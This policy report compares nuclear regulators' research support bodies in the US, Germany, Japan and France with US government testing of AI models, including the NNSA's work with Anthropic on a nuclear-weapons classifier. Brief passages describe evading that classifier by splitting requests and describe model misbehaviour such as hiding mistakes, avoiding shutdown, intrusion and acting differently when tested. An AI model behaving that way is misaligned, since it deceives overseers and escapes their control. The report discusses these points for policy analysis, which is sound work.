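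DOE applied for a licence on 3 June 2008. The Obama administration then stopped the licensing and design work, citing Nevada's continued opposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*. The NRC had paid for the center mainly from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which was financed by fees on nuclear electricity. The NRC received its last appropriation from the fund in fiscal year 2011.

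In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review with the money it had left, about $13.5 million. NRC staff finished their safety report in January 2015 with the center's help. They found that the design met most requirements, but they advised against authorizing construction because DOE lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. By the end of November 2022 only $241,678 of the money remained, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2022).

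The center survived by broadening its work. In 2014 the NRC set up a contract for tasks that matched the center's skills but fell outside the charter. The tasks included reviews of earthquake safety after Fukushima, fire risk assessments, environmental reviews of uranium sites and changes to power plant licences. In its 2018 justification for not seeking competing bids, reposted by G2Xchange (2018), the NRC called such work necessary to maintain the breadth and depth of the center's skills.

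The contracts nevertheless shrank by more than half, after inflation, between 2002 and 2018. The 2002 contract was worth $86.2 million, according to SAM Daily's *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* (2002). SwRI (2012) valued a renewal at almost $76 million over five years, and SwRI (2018) announced one worth up to $52 million.

In October 2021 SwRI told the NRC that it had been running the center at a loss for several years. The loss was $600,000 in fiscal year 2021 and $1.5 million in 2022. The two sides spent months negotiating a reorganization and cost cuts. SwRI also claimed that the NRC owed it $599,414 for 89 finished tasks, because the agency had asked it to hold back its final bills and lacked the staff to process them. Those bills were on average more than three years overdue. The inspector general was satisfied with the NRC's case for renewing the contract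 but not with its handling of the bills.

SwRI has also looked for other customers. Its brochure *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications* advertises the center's help to operators of nuclear facilities as well as to regulators. Its leaflet *Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* lists two conditions for NRC work: the job must match the center's special skills and must not create a potential conflict of interest. The second condition was easy to meet when nearly all of the center's work was for the NRC, but it takes more checking when the center also helps companies prepare licence applications.

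The center can still give the NRC a useful second opinion on a DOE laboratory's work. In May 2026 the agency hired the center to assess MACCS for $251,521, according to the contract database Govly. Sandia, a DOE laboratory, wrote MACCS, which calculates the consequences of a radioactive release.

### Three foreign designs

| Body | Owner | Main income | Large test reactors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
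| IRSN, France (2001–2024) | The state | State grant and a levy on nuclear operators | Used those of the French atomic energy commission | Published its advice under its own name |
| GRS, Germany (since the 1970s) | Federal government 46%, technical inspection bodies 46%, two states 4% each | Project contracts, mostly from federal ministries | None | Publishes many reports, on terms that depend on the client |
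| JNES, Japan (2003–2014) | The state, under the economy ministry | Government grants | Relied on those of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Published technical reports, within goals set by the ministry |

**Germany.** The Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS) is a nonprofit company that advises the federal environment ministry on nuclear safety. German states license reactors, and the ministry supervises the states. GRS wrote its own computer codes for coolant flow and accidents and carried out Germany's first large study of plant risk, published in 1979. The reactor manufacturer Siemens operated the full-size vessel that Germany built for the 2D/3D emergency cooling tests; GRS did not own it.

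GRS's ownership creates a conflict of interest that no DOE laboratory has. The states hire technical inspection bodies to check nuclear plants, and some of these bodies own shares in GRS. When GRS advises the ministry on how well a state is supervising a plant, it may have to judge the work of its own shareholders. The mix of owners does prevent the reactor companies, or any one ministry, from controlling GRS alone.

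Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. GRS still works on waste, decommissioning and foreign reactors, some of them close to the German border. This work has preserved its expertise, but it depends on ministries continuing to order projects.

**Japan.** The government created the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) in October 2003, after the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted falsifying inspection records. JNES carried out some inspections, ran accident calculations and took over safety research from other bodies, including the corporation that had shared the cost of Sandia's containment tests. It worked for the nuclear regulator, but the regulator was part of the economy ministry, so JNES still answered to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

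It also separated the specialists from the officials who made the decisions. Those officials changed posts within the ministry every few years, so many had little time to learn the subject. After Fukushima, Japan moved regulation to a new independent authority, which absorbed JNES in March 2014 and gained about 400 specialists. The test reactors stayed outside the authority, so it still commissions experiments from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which also develops nuclear technology.

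### The French merger

Until 2001, most of the people who assessed reactor safety in France worked for a branch of the atomic energy commission (CEA), which developed the country's reactors. That year the government moved them into a separate research institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), which also monitored radiation and studied its effects on health.

IRSN had its own fire laboratories, but its most important reactor experiments, including the French tests of power surges in long-used fuel, took place in the CEA's Cabri and Phébus reactors. IRSN designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the CEA ran the reactors. IRSN's researchers thus relied on another organization's reactors, much as NRC project managers did when they ordered tests in Idaho.

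The arrangement differed more in how the advice was handled. IRSN assessed the safety case and gave its opinion to the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), which made the decision. IRSN wrote 200 to 300 opinions a year and published most of them, so anyone could compare a published opinion with ASN's decision and ask why ASN had departed from the advice.

In February 2023, while preparing to order a new series of reactors, the French government proposed to merge ASN and IRSN. The National Assembly rejected the first attempt. That July a report by OPECST, the parliamentary office that evaluates science and technology, supported a single independent authority, and the merger became law on 21 May 2024. On 1 January 2025 the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) replaced both bodies. It brought together about 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials, according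 to the National Assembly. IRSN's service for measuring workers' radiation exposure went to the CEA.

Supporters of the merger argued that France did not have enough specialists to divide between two organizations while it was building reactors again. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's chairman, defended the merger at a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025). He said the engineers who assess a file and those who prepare the decision need the same technical skills, and that some groups, such as the experts on human and organizational factors, are too small to split. American experience suggests that a merger alone does not ensure that regulatory staff use research, since the NRC's licensing staff made little use of results from the agency's own researchers in the 1980s.

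Opponents argued that whoever makes a decision should not control the assessment of the risk. CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union paper, called this separation an internationally recognized principle for health and environmental risks. According to Batinfo, four unions also complained that the government had announced the reform suddenly and without an impact study, and that the reform would waste time and money just when the industry needed rigorous controls.

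As a compromise, ASNR's internal rules separate expert assessment from decision-making case by case, so an engineer may be the expert on one file and prepare the decision on another. At the hearing, Maxime Laisney, a member of the National Assembly, asked why ASNR would not put the two jobs in separate units with separate managers. He doubted that one person could keep switching between two professional cultures, and thought that plant operators might speak less openly to someone who could later rule against them. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, an ASNR commissioner, answered that experts and decision-makers had long attended the same meetings and that the large operators she had asked were not worried. The operators' answers are weak evidence, however, because they had to keep working with ASNR whatever they thought of it.

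The timing of publication also changed, and ASNR now normally publishes an expert opinion with its decision unless earlier publication seems more useful. Abadie said this would make the authority's work easier to follow without reducing transparency. Dominique Voynet, another member of the Assembly, wanted a fixed deadline for opinions that do not lead to a decision, but the rules left the timing to internal procedures. Readers can no longer count on learning of a disagreement while the decision is still open, although they can find it afterwards.

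The rules improved during consultation. Staff objected that the first draft repeatedly described expert work as something the decision-making staff "ordered". The final version lets experts raise safety concerns on their own initiative and adds a chapter on scientific integrity. A scientific director signs researchers' outside contracts to guard against conflicts of interest. Representatives of the private-law staff, the 75 percent of employees without civil-service status, approved of the changes but still opposed the draft on which they were formally consulted.

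### Early evidence from France

Most of what is known about the first two years comes from ASNR itself. Its director general, Gupta (2026), reported in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that work had continued without interruption and that ASNR had opened a single emergency center and hired the scientific director. An ethics committee began work only in December 2025. The technical departments had not yet been reorganized in March 2026, so the benefits that supporters expected from mixing the teams had had little time to appear.

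The merger also had costs, including €15.7 million in pay rises. Early in 2025 France had no new budget, and the temporary rules did not renew some taxes that had gone to IRSN. Abadie told Parliament that ASNR could pay salaries but was considerably short of money for its operations, though he called the shortage manageable.

Gupta wants staff to be able to move between ASNR and the companies it regulates, because specialists are scarce and both sides can learn from the exchange. Such moves increase the need for ethics rules. Abadie used to run the national agency for radioactive waste, which ASNR regulates, and he has promised to stay out of decisions about waste.

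La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reported that in October 2026 ASNR invited bids from outside firms to examine the environmental study for two new reactors at Gravelines. The tender shows that even a regulator with about 2,000 employees buys some of its expertise. ASN and IRSN also used outside experts before they merged to form ASNR, so this one contract is not a sign that the merger weakened it.

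Gupta's account includes no figures for how long reviews take, how often decisions depart from expert advice or how much research ASNR publishes. Comparing those figures with the ones from before 2025 would show more than any description of the new organization. Foreign regulators are due to review ASNR in 2027.

### Dedicated and shared bodies compared

The Texas center had the clearest advantage over DOE's laboratories in independence from the promoter. Its researchers could dispute DOE's estimate of the volcanic risk without contradicting the owner of their workplace. JNES had no such advantage, because its regulator belonged to the promoting ministry. A dedicated body can be no more independent of the promoter than the regulator it serves. It also depends on that regulator more than a national laboratory does. Sandia can lose an NRC order and continue its weapons work, whereas the Texas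 center would have had much more to lose by annoying the NRC.

None of the four dedicated bodies owned a large test reactor, so a regulator that chose this model would still have to use another organization's. IRSN had the best access, through long-term programs at the CEA, but this made it dependent on the organization it had left in 2001. A dedicated body's advantage is in designing tests and interpreting the data. This advantage is greatest in work that needs little equipment, such as risk studies and checks of computer codes, which also make up a good part of what the NRC buys from DOE's laboratories.

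The record on maintaining expertise is mixed. The Texas center kept a team on one subject for more than 20 years, as the NRC had hoped, but then nearly lost its purpose when a president stopped the repository. A large laboratory can move people to another sponsor's project until the regulator needs them again. But it can also decide the other project is more interesting, and the regulator has no claim on the people who left.

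Costs are the hardest to compare. A small center has to spread the cost of its managers, computers and quality checks over few projects. If these cost $2 million a year, they would equal about 12 percent of the yearly average under the center's 2002 contract and 19 percent of the most it could earn under the 2018 one. In June 2018 the NRC began paying such costs through a separate order. DOE's laboratories spread them over many customers, and DOE usually pays to dismantle shared facilities. But when a laboratory has a conflict of interest, the NRC needs waivers, extra reviews and repeated calculations, and it does not publish their cost. IRSN's spending is not a useful comparison either, because much of it went on radiation monitoring and health research that the NRC's research office does not do.

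## What national laboratories do in AI testing now

No US agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Several of the laboratories that work for the NRC also help test AI.

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

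CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In 2021 the NRC's research office had about $80 million for its staff and contracts. CAISI could hardly employ its own specialists in nuclear weapons, dangerous germs and hacking on $10 million a year, so it works with agencies that already have them.

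### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's main link to the laboratories is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor announced on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten DOE laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

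The Department of Energy names Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia among the ten, and PNNL (2024) announced its membership that December. All five have worked for the NRC. Livermore, for example, supplied the earthquake estimates for the 1990 risk study, and Pacific Northwest carried out environmental reviews for licence renewals.

The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological weapons, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. A company can hardly judge its own model's answers about nuclear and radiological weapons. A detailed, confident answer about bomb design might be completely wrong. Only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether the model's answer would help a weapon builder, and that person usually cannot explain a mistake to the company without revealing a secret.

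Taskforce members are to jointly develop tests, assess risks and hold red-team exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each member contributes expertise, equipment and resources. By contrast, when the NRC hires a laboratory, it writes the statement of work, pays for the work and owns the report. A laboratory that funds its own work can decide how much of its specialists' time to give CAISI. NIST's announcement gives no budget for the taskforce and does not divide the work among the laboratories.

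CAISI also appears to have no legal claim on the laboratories like the one section 205 gives the NRC. Neither NIST's announcements about the taskforce and the company agreements nor the June 2026 executive order on testing AI models cites such a law. The Economy Act, a general law on purchases between agencies, lets CAISI pay DOE for laboratory work but does not require DOE to accept the work. If DOE needed the same specialists for a weapons project, CAISI would have to persuade DOE to release them.

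Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory AI evaluation program at DOE, but it was still a bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* instead proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department.

### Access to models before release

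OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements had been updated and were still in force then (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

The agreements let the government test a model both before and after its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Staff from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST does not say how many of these evaluations involved a national laboratory or how long any of them took.

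Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. A finished model usually refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testing it mainly measures the refusals. When a model doesn't refuse, evaluators can find out what a user could learn by getting around the safeguards, or a thief by stealing the model. A thorough evaluation needs both versions, because testing the ordinary one shows how well the safeguards work.

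Evaluators can also work in classified environments, where they can ask classified questions. This is one of the clearest reasons to involve the laboratories, which already have secure computers and staff with security clearances.

CAISI depends on AI companies for access to their models, much as the NRC depends on applicants for plant data. But the NRC can deny a licence to an applicant that refuses to answer its questions, while an AI company can withhold a version of its model from CAISI and still release the product.

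The government has since given other agencies the leading role on cyber risks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

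The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, and does not name DOE or its laboratories. The agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could still ask a laboratory for help. The order also prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

### What the government publishes

CAISI has published some of its work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models performed worse in several areas, including accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

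In June 2026, Hsiao cited a newspaper report that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News.

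The testing rules are also secret. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information about the framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

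There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A list of the weapons questions that a model answers correctly would help anyone trying to build a weapon, and companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if the details became public. But publishing the method, the model's name and a general conclusion would usually reveal much less. The NRC publishes most of its contractors' research, which lets outsiders find mistakes in it. If CAISI publishes nothing, only people with access can tell whether a test was too easy.

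CAISI's leadership has also changed often. In April 2026 it lost a new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

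Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The officials did not describe any altered results, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing an alteration because the reports are unpublished.

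### Testing Claude on nuclear weapons questions

The best-documented case of laboratory involvement predates TRAINS. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for an advanced AI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

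Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found. The published results are from a second project, in which Anthropic, the NNSA and DOE laboratories built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it but does not name the laboratories.

After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list in a form it could legally share with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

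Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic used the NNSA's comments to improve the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

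In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since all its mistakes were missed harmful prompts, these figures also reveal the make-up of the test:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

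Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. A 1 percent false alarm rate matters when nearly everyone who asks has an innocent reason. The example below is invented but uses the detection rate from Anthropic's test.

| Type of conversation | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
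|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmless | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged conversations would be harmful, so Anthropic would need a second check before acting on a flag.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. Anthropic does not report detection or false alarm rates for real use.

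The test is good evidence that the classifier learned to recognize the kinds of questions the NNSA had described, but weaker evidence that it would catch a determined weapon builder, who might split a request into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic itself built the classifier, generated the prompts and published the results, though the NNSA checked the labels.

None of these percentages measures how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA's red-teaming addressed that question, but its findings remain undisclosed. The NNSA gave Anthropic knowledge it could not have obtained elsewhere, as Idaho and Sandia did for the NRC. But the NRC, as the regulator, ordered the laboratories' work and usually published it, whereas Anthropic decided what to report about tests of its own product.

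### Misuse and unintended goals

Weapons and cyber tests measure what a person could do with a model's help. Other research examines what a model might do without being asked while carrying out an ordinary task, such as breaking into a computer to finish the job, hiding a mistake or trying to avoid shutdown.

This second problem gained political attention in 2026, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the bill was still waiting for a committee to consider amendments, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

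NIST does not name unintended goals among the areas for TRAINS, although its list is open-ended. A test of hacking ability can provide relevant evidence, because a model that cannot break into a computer cannot do so without being told to, but the test does not show whether a capable model would try.

A project at Lawrence Livermore comes somewhat closer. In April 2026 the laboratory and DOE's cybersecurity office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models that help plan and run energy systems, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Power companies and their suppliers can upload models, compare them, and run simulated attacks on them. The results indicate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how well it works when something fails.

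The testbed measures unsafe behaviour mainly when an attacker causes it. Someone who tampers with a model's data can make it give bad advice, and the remedy for that unreliability is better security. Even without an attacker, a model may disregard its instructions to reach a goal, and it might behave well in a test if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI have developed another kind of test, which evaluates how scientists in a biology laboratory can safely use models that handle images or sound as well as text. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the aim was to measure a model's effects more realistically than text questions can.

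The testing that CAISI, DOE and the companies have described most fully deals with misuse and attacks. This fits the laboratories' traditional strengths, since a weapons physicist can recognize a dangerous answer about bombs but has no special advantage in working out why a model did not follow an instruction. The laboratories may also be studying unintended goals in other projects, as they employ thousands of computer scientists and do not announce everything they do.

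The government has given the second subject to the Commerce Department, at least on paper. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the department to promote research on interpretability, control and robustness, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and control research looks for ways to limit the harm that a model could do if it doesn't follow instructions. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly in unexpected conditions.

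Such research often requires more access than a test of a model's weapons knowledge. Evaluators can ask a model questions to judge whether it has knowledge it should not share, but they may need its internal calculations, earlier versions and information about its training to find out why it misbehaved. In its description of the company agreements, NIST mentions "targeted research" as well as evaluations, but does not say whether companies provide any of this material.

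### Laboratories as partners of the AI companies

DOE also wants its laboratories to use far more AI. Its main program for this is the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery by bringing together government, laboratories and companies. By April 2026 DOE had announced $293 million in competitive funding for the program's 26 scientific and technical challenges. That is 29 times CAISI's annual budget, though it also covers a challenge to secure AI tools against attack.

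Congress has also given DOE $150 million, available through 2026, for laboratories and companies to build AI models for science, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The laboratories have decades of scientific data, much of it raw, and supercomputers that can generate more by simulating materials, energy systems or nuclear reactions. AI companies want this data because they are running short of good training data. A laboratory might therefore help improve a model that its own staff later evaluate.

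OpenAI's work with DOE shows how close these relationships have become. The company has installed its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia can also use. It held an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried advanced models on problems in their fields and gave feedback. In December 2025, OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum on sharing information and planning joint work, with separate agreements to follow for specific projects.

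In August 2025, Idaho National Laboratory hosted a meeting of eight laboratories and research centers, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, to speed up the use of AI across DOE, according to its *National labs launch AI collaboration at Idaho roundtable* (2025). The participants discussed common standards, security and legal limits. Sandia is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to CSIS.

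Livermore and Sandia belong to the taskforce that supports CAISI's testing and can also use OpenAI's models for their research. An evaluator at either laboratory might have to report a serious fault in a product that colleagues rely on. For nuclear work, section 170A requires a laboratory to disclose such relationships before the NRC places an order. NIST's announcements about TRAINS and the company agreements do not mention a similar rule.

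Using a company's model can also make a laboratory a better critic of it. Scientists who work with a model every day may notice failures that a short test would miss. A laboratory that uses AI in work related to nuclear weapons has strong reasons to want those failures found, whereas a laboratory that approves a faulty commercial reactor does not have to run it. This incentive is strongest for faults that would harm the laboratory's own work and gives less protection against overlooking dangers to the public, such as a model that helps terrorists.

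The partnerships also create security risks. The most sensitive weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the research around them is not. CSIS warns that every additional company or cloud service gives hackers another way in, and that unreleased models are valuable targets. Models without safeguards would be especially dangerous if stolen. A hacker who only wanted to steal a company's model might also reach systems close to nuclear weapons work, and the government could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack.

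### The White House Accord

The current arrangement includes company commitments as well as government testing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and originally had no deadlines.

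The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
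| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment, including whether the models enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The accord therefore deals with unintended behaviour more directly than the published list of TRAINS subjects, but it leaves the monitoring to the companies and the auditors they hire.

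None of the dated commitments gives CAISI or a national laboratory a role in the audits. The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In November the administration had not yet said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026.

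## Would the arrangement suit public AI safety research?

The companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) had already criticized developers for backing their safety claims with tests run by themselves or by vendors they chose. Several proposals would bring in testers the companies do not choose, and some would use the national laboratories.

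### The proposals

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make testing compulsory and put DOE in charge of it. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. DOE could propose a different definition of which systems are covered, but only Congress could put it into effect.

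A developer would have to take part in DOE's program and, on request, hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. DOE would carry out classified tests, including attacks by expert teams, and give the developer a report. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

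The bill would keep a model off the market if its developer stayed out of the program, but it would give DOE no power to stop the sale of a model that did badly in the tests, even if DOE concluded that the model helps terrorists build weapons. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, nevertheless called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosure and fines.

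The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after that. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to introduce the bill again. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes an earlier bill, now lapsed, that would have given DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks. A single program would have done both, much as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) once both promoted and regulated reactors.

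Other proposals would put the testers outside DOE. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a National AI Laboratory, a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under the Commerce Department. The laboratory could start with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full-size version, the plan points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense center with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

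The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes enlarging CAISI itself into "CAISI+". It estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would borrow DOE's classified computers until it had its own.

Mingyan Liu suggested in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that research centers already working for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could check the government's classified tests of hacking ability. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

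*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, would give DOE's laboratories a narrower job. They would work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to draw up, within six months, a scale of AI hazards modelled partly on DOE's categories for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then check whether each model had the safeguards its level required.

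Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has also asked for compulsory testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Under such a law, the tester could be a national laboratory or a private firm.

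Amodei has an obvious interest in the rules. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its lead. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves. The suspicion is a good reason to watch who writes the tests and who licenses the testers. A company should do neither under any of these plans.

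### A regulator that orders the work

The NRC buys research because it has to decide whether to grant or refuse licences. No US agency has the power to license AI models, and federal tests of the models' hacking abilities are voluntary.

Liu objected that the June 2026 executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for those tests and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. An outside laboratory could help catch such mistakes. But meeting the standard leads only to a request for early access, so even an accurate result would not oblige a company to change anything.

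The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require companies to cooperate, but it would not create a regulator separate from DOE, which owns the laboratories. DOE would run the tests, probably with its own laboratories, while also promoting the use of AI in science. That is closer to the AEC than to the arrangement that replaced it. To copy the NRC, Congress would have to give another agency the power to refuse a release and to commission tests from DOE.

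Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have said they want AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might support safety rules after seeing the results of inaction. Until one of these bills becomes law, the laboratories can produce findings for CAISI or DOE, but neither agency can act on them as the NRC does.

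### A right to laboratory services

Congress could easily meet this condition. In a few sentences, Section 205 of the 1974 Act gave the NRC its claim on other agencies' laboratories, and a similar clause would do the same for CAISI or a new regulator.

The legal right to order research is of little use to an agency that cannot pay for it. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover about 24 studies that each cost as much as the nuclear data study the NRC ordered from Oak Ridge in 2019. If CAISI split its budget about equally between contracts and its own staff, as the NRC's research office did in 2021, it could afford about 12.

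CAISI would also be a minor customer. Running Oak Ridge's main computing facility costs roughly $200 million to $300 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ memo. A clause like section 205 would not give CAISI priority access to a supercomputer.

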